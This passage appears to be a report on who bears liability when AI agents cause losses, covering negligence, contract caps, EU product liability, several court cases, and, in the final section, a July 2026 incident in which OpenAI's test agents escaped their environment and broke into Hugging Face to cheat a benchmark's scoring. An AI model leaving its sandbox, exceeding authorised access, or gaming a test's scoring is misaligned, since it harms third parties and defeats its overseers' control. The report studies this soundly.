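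Better traces could help with the first problem. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) proposes pricing agents from their execution traces. On 1,000 traces of coding tasks, controls chosen using the traces cut the average loss in the worst 5 percent of cases by 72 percent. Experts who checked 300 of the study's labels accepted 295 unchanged. But nobody lost money in these tasks, so the study had to model the losses, and insurers can't learn from the result what a deleted customer table costs.

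Analysts quoted by Big “I” expect insurers to divide AI exclusions into blanket exclusions and narrower ones that restore cover for AI use that the policyholder discloses and an auditor can check. Under a narrower exclusion, the wholesaler would need its agent's records to qualify for cover, so it would no longer benefit from failing to keep them.

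## Who can be sued when an agent causes a loss?

A claim on the operator's liability insurance requires showing that the operator is liable, and in some cases courts make this easier by deciding in advance who is liable for a mistake. If a delivery driver carelessly backs a van into a shop window, the shop's owner can sue the delivery company without showing that the company itself did anything wrong, because employers are liable for their employees' carelessness at work.

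Contracts have a similar effect. The café ordered its oven from the wholesaler. If the wholesaler missed a promised delivery date, it broke the contract, whether an agent or an employee deleted the order. To prove its claim, the café needs the order, the date the oven arrived and some evidence of what the delay cost, but not the execution trace or the operator's name.

### Air Canada's chatbot

In November 2022, while looking for flights after a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot suggested that passengers could apply for the reduction afterwards. Moffatt booked, applied later and learned from the airline's staff that it didn't allow this. According to Law360 Canada's *Court rejects Air Canada’s ‘remarkable’ denial of liability*, Moffatt claimed the C$880 difference between the two fares. The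 case went to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims.

Air Canada argued that it couldn't be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal read this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. It called this "a remarkable submission", as quoted by the law firm Lerners, and held that the chatbot was just part of the airline's website. Air Canada also pointed out that another page of the site gave the correct rule, but the tribunal saw no reason why a customer should have to check one page against another.

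In February 2024 the tribunal found that the airline hadn't taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. It awarded Moffatt $650.88 in damages (Thompson, 2024, *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man*). Moffatt had a screenshot of the chatbot's answer and didn't have to explain why the chatbot gave it.

Moffatt v. Air Canada is a weak precedent. The tribunal's decisions don't bind other courts, and Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, calls this one a low-level decision with rather superficial analysis. Air Canada also told the tribunal almost nothing about how the chatbot worked. A company with more at stake would bring test results and expert witnesses to show it had been careful.

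### The defence that California removed

Since 1 January 2026, California's Assembly Bill 316 (AB 316) has barred the kind of argument Air Canada made. A defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI may not argue that the AI autonomously caused the harm. According to Public.Law's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, the definition of AI covers machine-based systems whose outputs can influence "physical or virtual environments", which is broad enough to include any agent in this report.

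Under the law, the claimant still has to prove a case, and FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code* shows that defendants keep their other defences, including evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of "any other person or entity". The bookkeeping agent's operator could therefore argue that the wholesaler's failed backup caused most of the loss, or that the wholesaler gave the agent more access than it needed. But an agent is presumably neither a person nor an entity, so the operator couldn't ask a jury to put 40 percent of the blame on the agent and leave that share unpaid.

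The operator cannot argue that the agent decided by itself, but it can still argue that no careful company would have expected the agent to do what it did. Both arguments rest on the same facts, so courts will have to decide where one ends and the other begins. The foreseeability argument is probably weak for deletions, because after Replit and PocketOS an operator can hardly claim that nobody could have expected them.

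### Workday and the rejected applicants

It is harder to tell in advance which company is responsible when one company's software does another's work. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with a disability, applied for more than a hundred jobs at companies that screened applicants with Workday's software. All of them rejected him, often within minutes. In February 2023 he sued Workday rather than the employers, as Chang recounts in *Algorithm as Agent*.

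US discrimination law can apply to an employer's agents, in the legal sense of people or companies that act on its behalf. In 2024 the court accepted that Workday could be one. Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* explains that employers had plausibly delegated to Workday their traditional job of rejecting and advancing candidates, and that the ruling relied heavily on how much the software decided by itself. The software's autonomy therefore counted against Workday, although Air Canada had offered autonomy as an excuse.

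The case hasn't reached trial. Judge Rita Lin largely refused to dismiss Mobley's amended claims in mid-2026, according to *The Workday AI litigation moves forward* (Fellows, 2026). More than 15,000 people have joined the age discrimination claim. On 10 November Workday asked the judge to break up that group and to refuse to certify wider classes that could include millions of applicants. She will hear both requests on 9 March 2027.

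Members of the group must show that Workday's AI features scored, sorted, ranked or screened them. Workday's main argument against the group is that there is no evidence of this for most members. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports from Workday's filings that applicants described the same outcomes, rejection or silence, at 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and at nearly 500 that hadn't. This is only Workday's account, but if the judge accepts it, each applicant may have to prove individually that the software affected their application, using records that Workday and the employers hold.

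Employers can still be liable when a plaintiff sues the vendor. In *AI Hiring Tools Under Fire*, SGR Law expects vendors and employers to be jointly liable and to dispute which of them must reimburse the other. Since October 2026, Connecticut has barred employers from using AI as a defence to discrimination claims, according to Mills (2026) in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*.

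### Amazon and the shopping assistant

Perplexity's web browser, Comet, has an assistant that can shop for the user. The assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions on where to go next, but only the user's browser communicates with Amazon. Amazon told Perplexity that its AI products had no permission to use the store. Perplexity declined to label the assistant's visits in a way that would have let Amazon block them.

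Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US anti-hacking law, and a similar California law. A district court issued a preliminary injunction in March 2026, and the Ninth Circuit lifted it on 4 August. The federal act punishes "whoever" accesses a computer without authorisation. The Ninth Circuit judges held that Perplexity's assistant was "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", so the user, not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon's computers.

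Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) stresses that this depended heavily on the product's design. If the bookkeeping agent logged in to a supplier's website from its operator's servers, a court might well decide that the operator had accessed the site. The judges also left open whether Perplexity could be liable for the assistant's actions in other contexts, including tort claims, which cover civil wrongs such as negligence.

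The ruling may move the risk to users. The law professor Eric Goldman asks where users stand legally if Perplexity is not liable, in a comment on McCarthy (2026) in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*. The court noted that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service, so a customer who sends an assistant to the store could be breaking a contract.

MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that on 10 September the appeals court rejected another attempt by Amazon to block the assistant. Eleven days later Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies heavily on contract law. The complaint also accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something inconsistent with what Perplexity's own servers showed, according to Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026). Contract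 claims can succeed where hacking claims fail. The data company hiQ won an appeal against LinkedIn on the anti-hacking law, but the case ended with a $500,000 judgment against hiQ after a court found that it had breached LinkedIn's user agreement.

None of these cases involved a deleted database or a mistaken payment. No court seems to have ordered an operator to pay for either yet, so a claimant would have to rely on ordinary negligence and contract law.

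### Negligence in four steps

California's general rule makes people responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of "ordinary care or skill", as the California Senate Judiciary Committee notes in its analysis of AB 316. A claimant has to prove four things:

| Step | Question | In the wholesaler's case |
|---|---|---|
| Duty | Did the operator have to protect this claimant from this kind of loss? | Doubtful if the loss is only financial |
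| Breach | Did it take less care than a reasonable company would? | Perhaps, if it left out an approval step |
| Causation | Did the lack of care cause the loss? | In part, but the failed backup made things worse |
| Damage | What did the claimant lose? | $6,000 with receipts and an estimated $14,000 |

Breach of duty is harder to prove for an agent than for an employee. A delivery company is liable when its driver carelessly causes a loss. If courts treat an agent as a tool, its mistake isn't carelessness in itself, so the claimant has to find a careless decision by a person or company, such as releasing the agent without testing it. An execution trace may show a delete command, but not what the operator's engineers knew six months earlier. The claimant needs their emails, test results and earlier complaints to show that.

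In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand suggested a test that many courts still use as a guide. Leaving out a precaution is careless if

cost of the precaution < chance of the loss × size of the loss.

Suppose an approval step would cost the operator $3,000 a year, and each of its 500 customers has a one in 1,000 chance each year of losing $20,000 to a deletion. The expected loss is 500 × 0.001 × $20,000 = $10,000, so leaving the step out is careless. If the chance is one in 10,000, the expected loss is $1,000 and leaving it out is reasonable. Insurers don't yet have the claims history to tell those two rates apart, and a jury probably couldn't either.

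A claimant has a stronger case if the company already took the same precaution elsewhere. Railway's 48-hour delay for deletions made through its dashboard suggests it could have cheaply offered the same delay for deletions requested by software.

### Losses that are only money

Negligence claims over the most common agent failures often fail at the first step. Under the economic loss rule, many courts reject a negligence claim if the claimant lost money without suffering an injury or damage to property. The usual reason for the rule is that one mistake can cause financial loss to an almost unlimited number of people. In 2015 a gas leak near Los Angeles drove thousands of residents from their homes for months, and local businesses sued the gas company for lost trade. The Supreme Court of California rejected their negligence claims in 2019 because they had lost income without any damage to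 their property.

A related rule applies between parties to a contract. In *Sheen v. Wells Fargo* (2022), the same court refused to let a borrower sue a bank for carelessly handling a request to change a loan's terms. The wholesaler would face the same objection if it sued the operator for negligence over lost orders, and would have to sue under the contract instead. It could reply that deleting the table was property damage, but American courts have disagreed about whether data counts as property.

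The café has one helpful precedent against the operator. In *J'Aire v. Gregory* (1979), a contractor was slow to finish work on the heating and air conditioning at an airport restaurant. The restaurant had no contract with the contractor, but the California court let it sue for lost profits, partly because the work was bound to affect that particular business. The café's claim is weaker because the operator had probably never heard of the café, and the agent was tidying a database rather than working on the café's premises or equipment.

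False statements are an exception. Moffatt lost only money and still won, because a claim for negligent misrepresentation can cover losses from relying on wrong information. An agent's false statements may therefore be easier to sue over than its actions. If Replit's customer had paid to rebuild its data because the agent falsely said the data couldn't be recovered, the customer might have had a better claim for the cost of rebuilding than for the deletion.

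If the agent pays the wrong supplier, that supplier becomes another possible defendant. The wholesaler can usually demand the money back from it without proving that anyone was careless, but this doesn't help if the money went to a thief who has disappeared.

### What the contracts leave

If there is a contract, its terms largely determine how much the claimant can recover. If the operator's contract with its customers includes the same twelve-month cap that Hua and colleagues found in model developers' terms, the customers bear most of a large loss.

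Suppose a faulty model update makes the bookkeeping agent delete the customer tables of all 500 customers, and each loses $20,000. Each pays the operator $1,200 a year. The operator pays the model developer $180,000 a year. Even if everyone agrees that the developer was at fault and no exception applies, the caps divide the loss like this:

| Who bears the loss | Calculation | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
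| Model developer | Its cap with the operator | $180,000 | 1.8% |
| Operator | 500 × $1,200, less $180,000 | $420,000 | 4.2% |
| Customers | 500 × $20,000, less $600,000 | $9,400,000 | 94% |

In this example, the operator did nothing wrong but loses more than the developer. The developer has little financial reason to spend more than $180,000 on preventing such an update for this operator, apart from the risk of losing it as a customer.

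An indemnity, which is a promise to cover another party's damages and legal costs if somebody else sues them, can shift losses further. AI developers commonly indemnify business customers against copyright claims over a model's output, but that doesn't cover a deleted table. They also commonly ask those customers to indemnify them against claims over the products the customers build. If a stranger sued the developer over the bookkeeping agent, the operator might have to pay the developer's damages and legal costs.

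Courts don't enforce every liability cap. Delta is trying to avoid CrowdStrike's cap by proving gross negligence. In *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw* (2025), the Supreme Court of California held that a contract can't limit damages for wilful injury. But most agent failures look like ordinary mistakes, and courts usually enforce contracts between businesses that cap liability for those.

The café never agreed to a liability cap with the operator, so it could in principle recover its whole loss. However, the economic loss rule may leave a stranger who has lost only money, as the café has, with no claim at all. A customer has a claim, but the cap tends to make it worth very little. Strangers do much better when an agent's mistake injures them or damages their property.

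### Dividing the blame

The wrong gas pressure from the wholesaler's agent and the fitter's oversight led to the café fire, which did $50,000 of damage. A jury can divide the fault by percentage without naming one decisive error, for example 50% to the fitter, 30% to the wholesaler and 20% to the agent's operator.

In California, any of the three can then be liable for the café's entire financial loss. If the fitter is bankrupt, the café can collect all $50,000 from the wholesaler. Many other states make each defendant pay only its own share, so the café would not recover the fitter's $25,000 there. If the jury finds the café 10 percent to blame, perhaps because it ignored a smell of gas, its damages in California fall to $45,000.

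A wholesaler that has paid the full $50,000 can ask the operator to contribute. Because the fitter can't pay, the two would normally split the loss in proportion to their blame, 30 to 20, so the operator would owe $20,000. But if the cap in their contract covers this kind of claim, the operator owes $1,200 and the wholesaler bears the remaining $48,800.

If two agents each destroy the same table and neither error counts as decisive, both operators could still be liable in California. Juries there decide whether each party's conduct was a substantial factor in the harm.

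### When nobody can show which one did it

Sometimes it's clear that one of several defendants caused the loss, but not which one. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters carelessly fired in the direction of a third, and a pellet hit him in the eye. He couldn't prove whose gun it came from. The Supreme Court of California held each shooter liable unless he could prove that the shot wasn't his.

Suppose the wholesaler gave agents from two operators the same database password, one of the agents deleted the table, and neither operator kept a usable log. If both operators had carelessly left out an approval step, a court might make each prove that its agent didn't delete the table. If only one was careless, the hunters' case doesn't apply, but the wholesaler could argue that the careless operator's agent probably deleted it.

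*Ybarra v. Spangard* (1944) better fits a customer who can't see the records. A patient woke from an appendix operation with an injured shoulder and couldn't tell which doctor or nurse had caused the injury. The court required everyone who had been in charge of him to explain what happened. The same reasoning would suit a customer whose data disappeared while several companies controlled the agents and the logs, but courts have rarely applied it outside medicine.

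A third Californian case, *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), involved a drug that many manufacturers made to the same formula. Women whose mothers had taken it decades earlier couldn't identify the maker, so the court allowed them to recover from each large manufacturer in proportion to its market share. Language models aren't interchangeable in that way, and the operator's bills normally show which model was used, unless the host secretly substituted another one.

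## How can a claimant prove that an AI system was defective and caused the harm?

Product liability law does not require the claimant to prove that the maker was careless, a rule known as strict liability. If a new kettle gives its owner an electric shock, the owner has to prove that the kettle was defective, meaning that it lacked the safety that the law entitles people to expect, that the owner suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. The maker then has to pay even if its factory took every sensible precaution.

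Software agents are harder to examine than the kettle, which an engineer can open to find the loose wire. Suppose a retired teacher subscribes to a home version of the bookkeeping agent and asks it to sort the files on her laptop. It deletes a folder of twenty years of family photographs, and a recovery firm charges her €900 to get them back. She has a receipt for the damage, but it is difficult to prove that the agent was defective and that the defect caused the deletion.

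The agent may act differently each time it gets the same request, because the model's choices are partly random. If it deletes the wrong folder in one task out of 5,000, an expert who repeats the claimant's request 100 times has a 98 percent chance of seeing nothing wrong. The expert would need about 15,000 runs for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one such deletion. The maker could then reply that a tired human makes more mistakes than that, and no law sets an acceptable rate.

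The operator may also have changed the model several times before anyone tests the agent, and tests of the current version prove little about the old one. The operator can blame the teacher's wording or a hidden instruction in one of her files. Earlier complaints and test results might settle the dispute, but the operator has them. Even a signed execution trace would show which command the agent sent but not whether a safer agent would have sent it.

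### Europe's new directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, replaces rules from 1985 and deals with several of these problems. It covers products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026. Some summaries use the original date of 9 December, which was corrected in May 2026.

A directive works through national laws, and many countries will be late in passing theirs. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's survey from late summer, found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished adopting the rules. Twelve countries had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and five, including Spain and Greece, had made no visible progress. Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026) reports that Germany published its law on 27 October and that Austria still had no government bill on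 4 December. At least four of the 27 member states have therefore adopted the rules. In countries that haven't, a claimant generally can't invoke the directive itself against a private company, although judges must interpret existing law in line with it as far as possible.

The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) lists software as a product in Article 4, and its preamble specifies that this includes AI systems and cloud services. The software's developer counts as its manufacturer, and so does a company that sells someone else's software under its own name.

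Under Article 8, the manufacturer is also liable for defective components that it built into the product. The teacher can therefore sue the operator without showing whether the model or the harness failed. She could also sue the model developer, but she would have to show that the model itself was defective. Free open-source software is exempt if nobody supplies it commercially, but a company that builds it into a paid product is liable for its defects.

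Information isn't a product, which could matter for agents that mainly write. In 2021, under the old rules, the EU's Court of Justice held that a newspaper wasn't a defective product even though its health column gave harmful advice. The operator of the agent that wrote the wrong gas pressure could argue that it also supplied only information. This argument looks much weaker for a deletion, because the software carried it out itself.

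### Whose losses count

Only people, not companies, can claim under the directive. Article 6 covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), and damage to property and data, but its exceptions exclude most of the agent failures described so far.

| Loss | Covered? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The teacher's photographs | Yes | She used the data privately |
| The same photographs, with a free backup | Usually nothing to pay | She can restore them at no cost |
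| A freelancer's client files on a home laptop | No | The data had a professional use |
| The laptop itself, used for work and leisure | Yes | Only property used exclusively for work is excluded |
| The wholesaler's customer table | No | The claimant is a company and the data is professional |
| Money sent to the wrong account | No | The loss is purely financial |

If the same defect deleted the teacher's photographs and the wholesaler's customer table, the teacher could recover her €900, but the wholesaler would have to rely on its contract or on negligence to recover a much larger loss. A separate AI Liability Directive, proposed in 2022, would have made negligence claims over AI easier to prove, but the Commission withdrew it in 2025. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that members of the European Parliament disagree about reviving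 it.

ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) makes the same distinction for financial agents. JPMorgan makes customers bear the losses its AI agent causes, and the directive wouldn't change who bears financial losses.

Where the directive applies, victims can recover the first €500 of property damage, which the old rules excluded. Article 15 also stops a maker from using a contract to limit what it owes injured people, but this protection doesn't extend to the operator. If a faulty model update deleted the photographs of 1,000 home users, causing each a €900 loss, the operator could owe €900,000. If its contract with the model developer capped the developer's liability at €180,000, the operator might recover no more than that. The users could avoid the cap by suing the developer directly.

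### Updates, attackers and surprises

A maker normally isn't liable for a defect that arose after it released the product. Article 11 removes this defence for software that the maker still controls, and a maker that can send updates still has control. The maker of a cloud-hosted agent almost always does. The teacher therefore doesn't need to show whether the defect existed when she subscribed or came with a later update. A maker can also be liable for failing to supply an update needed for safety.

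Under Article 13, the maker still owes the teacher the full amount if a prompt injection (an attacker's hidden instruction) and a defect in the agent together caused the deletion. She must show that the agent was defective, perhaps because it obeyed text in a file as if she had typed it. Her own carelessness can reduce the award, so the operator would probably ask why she had no backup.

According to the preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour "should remain liable for behaviour that causes harm", so it can't simply plead that its model behaved unpredictably. It can escape liability by proving that the state of scientific knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. Reed Smith reports that Finland will continue to exclude this defence and Germany will keep it. The defence would probably fail anyway for unapproved deletions, because that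 risk is already well known.

### Disclosure and presumptions

Under Article 9, a claimant who presents enough evidence to make their claim plausible can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the judge can protect trade secrets, for example by restricting who may attend a hearing. The defendant may have to compile a new document rather than hand over thousands of unexplained log entries. According to Reed Smith, Belgium's government accepts that this goes beyond its existing court procedure.

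Article 10 leaves the burden of proof on the claimant but lists situations in which the court presumes part of the case:

| What the claimant establishes | What the court presumes | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| The defendant failed to disclose relevant evidence | A defect | The operator won't hand over its trace |
| The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | A defect | It lacks a log that the law requires |
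| An obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage | A defect | Asked to rename photographs, the agent deletes them |
| The product was defective and the damage is typical of that defect | Causation | An agent known to ignore folder limits deletes files outside its folder |
| Proof is excessively difficult, and a defect or causal link is likely | Either or both | Nobody can explain why the model chose the command |

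The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions. In the teacher's case, it might show that she asked the agent to remove old folders and approved the list.

The last row was most obviously written with AI in mind. Many European courts require a high degree of probability, which may be impossible to reach when a case depends on the workings of a neural network. Under that rule, the teacher would have to show only that a defect was likely, not explain how the model works or why that makes proof difficult. Finland and Sweden have proposed even easier conditions, and Reed Smith questions whether the directive allows them.

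Mondaq describes a 2015 ruling in which the EU Court of Justice held that a pacemaker from a group with an unusually high failure rate could count as defective without proof that the particular device was faulty. Copies of one AI model version are more alike than any two pacemakers, so evidence from one user's failure may well help another user prove a defect, provided both used the same harness and settings.

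Under the disclosure rule, however, a company can disclose only evidence that it has. If the operator never kept a trace, its absence leads to a presumption of defect only where the law required a trace. The EU's AI Act requires automatic logs for systems it classes as high-risk, and a program that sorts photographs or invoices doesn't normally qualify. A maker could avoid some awkward disclosures by recording very little, although a judge might then find proof excessively difficult and apply the last presumption.

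### Two American tests

American product liability is mostly state law, and courts use two main tests for a defective design. Under the consumer-expectations test, a design is defective if the product is more dangerous than an ordinary user would expect. Under the other test, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk at an acceptable cost. Some states use one test, and others, including California, use both.

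The consumer-expectations test seems to suit the teacher, since users don't expect a sorting program to destroy photographs. But in *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), the Supreme Court of California limited the test to products whose safety people can judge from everyday experience. That might include an agent that deletes files in front of its user, but probably not one that mishandles a technical instruction between two databases.

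A claimant can prove an alternative design more easily for the harness than for the model. They can point to an approval step or a 48-hour delay before deletion, estimate its cost, and show that it would have saved the photographs. A claimant who proposes a better-trained model would have to show that it would have acted differently on that request without handling other requests worse. In California, the burden shifts to the maker once the claimant shows that the design caused the injury, and the maker then has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks (*Barker v. Lull*, 1978).

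American law has a counterpart to Europe's presumption about obvious malfunctions. Florida courts can let a jury infer a defect when a product malfunctions in normal use. *Product-Defect Presumption Lives On* (Rabb, 2026) reports that a Florida appeals court upheld a $103 million award against Ford after a modified Mustang exploded.

It is less settled whether AI software is a product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued the company behind Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters, after her 14-year-old son's suicide. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims proceed. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as missing age checks, but not for claims about the ideas or expressions in the chats. European law draws a similar distinction between software and information. The parties agreed to settle in January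 2026 without disclosing the terms, so no jury decided whether the design was defective or had caused the death.

Florida's June 2026 complaint against OpenAI also includes product-liability counts, and OpenAI may well argue that the claims are really about words. The proposed AI LEAD Act, which senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would define AI systems as products in federal law and let people sue developers for defective design. The bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends on 3 January 2027.

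### Benavides v. Tesla

The best example of proof from machine records is a car crash case. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with the driver-assistance system Autopilot on. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour (Insurance Journal, 2026). It hit a parked SUV and the two people standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and severely injuring Dillon Angulo.

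Angulo and the family of Benavides sued Tesla for defective design, failure to warn, defective manufacture and negligent misrepresentation, according to an order that the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida (2025) issued before the trial. Stempel (2025) reports in *Tesla Fails to End Florida Lawsuit Over Fatal Model S Crash* that Judge Beth Bloom dismissed the last two claims. Tesla blamed the driver, who admitted he hadn't been driving safely. Bloom held that this didn't automatically make him solely responsible, particularly because he had expected Autopilot to avoid the collision.

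The missing evidence was a "collision snapshot", data the car had saved around the moment of the crash. Tesla said it didn't have the data. In 2024 the plaintiffs obtained the car's control units from the Florida Highway Patrol, according to PC Gamer's *Tesla claimed to have lost key evidence in wrongful death suit*. Tesla advised switching the units on to see what was left, but greentheonly, a hacker consulting for the plaintiffs, objected.

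They worked from a forensic copy instead. Within minutes, in a Starbucks near Miami airport, greentheonly found the data, marked for deletion, and confirmation that Tesla had received the snapshot moments after the crash, according to the Washington Post's account as quoted by FlowingData (2025). Tesla later said in court that the data had been on its own servers all along, according to the Post's report as quoted by Pixel Envy.

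The data could show what the car did, but the plaintiffs still had to show that its design was defective. They argued that Tesla should have restricted Autopilot to the roads it was designed for and done more to keep drivers attentive. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* reports that Bloom thought a reasonable jury could find a defect because drivers could switch Autopilot on where it wasn't designed to work, including the road where the crash happened. The equivalent for the bookkeeping agent would be letting it run delete commands on a live database when the operator had designed it for test copies.

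In August 2025 the jury assigned 33 percent of the responsibility to Tesla and the rest to McGee, who wasn't a defendant in the trial. It valued the victims' total losses at $129 million. Tesla's share was $19.5 million for Benavides's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026).

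It mattered that the victims were bystanders. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* points out that in most states a driver with that much of the blame would have collected nothing. Under Europe's Article 13, the driver's fault wouldn't have reduced what Tesla owed the bystanders. Tesla would have owed the full $129 million in compensation on the jury's figures, although European courts rarely award punitive damages and usually value injuries lower.

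Europe's presumption against defendants who fail to disclose evidence might have helped the plaintiffs, but only after the court knew that Tesla had the data. The plaintiffs needed a hacker and the wrecked car's own computer to show that it did. If the only record of what the agent did is on the operator's servers, the teacher has no second copy.

Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) lists Tesla's appeal as pending. Tesla argued in its post-trial motion that the car wasn't defective, that McGee was the sole cause of the injuries and that the plaintiffs' expert evidence was unreliable. The Chamber, a business lobby, told the appeals court in July that the verdict would require carmakers to adopt features that aren't standard in the industry.

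Florida has also sided with Tesla, even though it is using product liability against OpenAI. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the state's attorney general, joined by Alabama and Georgia, asked the court to throw out the judgment or at least cut the punitive damages to three times the compensation, which would be about $128 million based on Tesla's share.

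### Who should bear the doubt?

Supporters of presumptions argue that the maker knows far more than the victim and controls most of the evidence. Makers reply that when nobody has the facts, a presumption only settles who pays, and a company may have to pay even though its product worked properly.

Both arguments are right. Suppose there are 100 claims of €10,000 each, and the evidence makes it 60 percent likely that a defect caused the loss in each case. If courts demand near certainty, every claimant loses, and the 60 real victims go without €600,000. If courts presume the defect and the maker can't rebut it, every claimant wins, and the maker pays €400,000 for losses it didn't cause. The presumption therefore leads to the smaller error. A maker with 100,000 customers could also recover the €400,000 by charging each €4 more, whereas a single victim can't spread a loss.

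The result reverses if judges interpret "likely" too loosely. At a probability of 30 percent, the presumption would make the maker pay €700,000 in wrongful awards to compensate victims who had lost €300,000. Wrongful awards would also weaken deterrence, just as wrongful convictions weaken the deterrent effect of bonds.

The presumption for withheld evidence is the easiest to defend, since an innocent maker can avoid it by handing over its records. The presumption for cases where proof is excessively difficult is more troubling, because it can apply to a maker that disclosed everything, and even a complete trace may not rebut it.

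Small makers have the most reason to worry, because they may have few customers over whom to spread the cost of a wrongful award, and a large claim could bankrupt them. Januschewsky, who is about to release an app built with an AI coding tool, thinks the new rules matter more to small software firms than the AI Act does. Article 8 allows countries to set up compensation schemes for victims of insolvent makers, but doesn't require them to.

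## What could a bond, an insurer and a court each do about the attack on Hugging Face?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI can afford a large damages award, unlike the small software makers who worry about Europe's new rules, and it has published a long account of what its agents did. The attack therefore shows what people can still dispute when everyone knows whose agents were responsible.

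### The attack

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and use security flaws. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and relied on an isolated test environment to contain them. According to OpenAI's August 2026 technical report, no model has solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and some of these may be impossible. Agents stuck on such tasks looked for ways to cheat. Some reached the internet from 8 July, and between 11 and 13 July they compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems.

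OpenAI let two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from the safety group Redwood Research study what the agents had done. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. About 700 of them joined the attack. Some 95 percent ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already publicly available.

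The agents copied four private code repositories and obtained production credentials. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that, according to Hugging Face, the agents also accessed five customer datasets.

### Which company was responsible?

| Date | OpenAI | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | Staff trace a security alert to an ExploitGym run but let it continue | |
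| 5 July | Staff find that agents have taken over an internal software service, and shut it down | |
| 7 July | Security tests resume | |
| 13 July | | Locks out the remaining agents |
| 16 July | | Announces the intrusion |
| 17 July | Asks, as a customer, whether its own data is safe | |
| 19 July | A new alert leads staff back to ExploitGym | |
| 20 July | Finds Hugging Face credentials in files its agents had saved | Confirms that it had already replaced two of them |
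| 21 July | Announces that its agents were involved | |

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) said that an autonomous agent system had carried out the intrusion, but that the company didn't know which model it used. The company's own investigation had found the name of an OpenAI server. This was weak evidence, because an intruder can plant a server name, and Hugging Face had already had to separate real damage from decoys. The link became convincing only when the two companies compared records. If OpenAI had deleted its files or said nothing, Hugging Face might have taken far longer to identify OpenAI, or might never have done so.

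### Which agent was responsible?

One agent looks like a ringleader but wasn't a main coordinator of the attack on Hugging Face. Another agent found the first working credentials, and a third directed much of the later activity. The apparent ringleader issued about a tenth of all the assignments on the message board while it was active, and 9 of 30 sampled agents had received work that traced back to it, but most of its assignments concerned ways to fool the test's scoring.

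Wijk and colleagues found that more than 90 percent of the 533 agents using the board during the attack quickly joined in. If any one of them had held back, another would probably have taken its place, so perhaps no single agent's error was decisive in the sense used for failed tasks. This doesn't affect who should pay, because OpenAI ran all the agents. But if the 700 agents had belonged to 40 operators, each operator could have argued that the attack would have happened without its agents.

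### Why did the agents do it?

The investigators could read the reasoning the models wrote before acting. They had an AI model tag the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and each agent could have several. It tagged 97 as wanting access to the scoring program or information about it, 89 as wanting solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 21 as wanting to help other agents. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored, while OpenAI describes the attack as an attempt to find or steal solutions.

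The tags are not strong evidence for either view, because the investigators had no time to check them carefully and GPT-5.6 Sol, which produced them, had also powered some of the attackers. The attack was unnecessary. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the answers, but they wrongly believed that the scoring program would check their transcripts and reject any answer obtained by cheating.

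Many agents recorded that they were breaking the rules. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." A few considered alerting a human, but none tried. A prosecutor would treat notes like these from a human burglar as close to a confession, but here they are evidence only of what the model wrote. The main US anti-hacking law requires intentional access, and nobody at OpenAI seems to have intended any. If a court treated the agents as tools, as the Ninth Circuit treated Perplexity's assistant, it would have to look for intent among OpenAI's staff.

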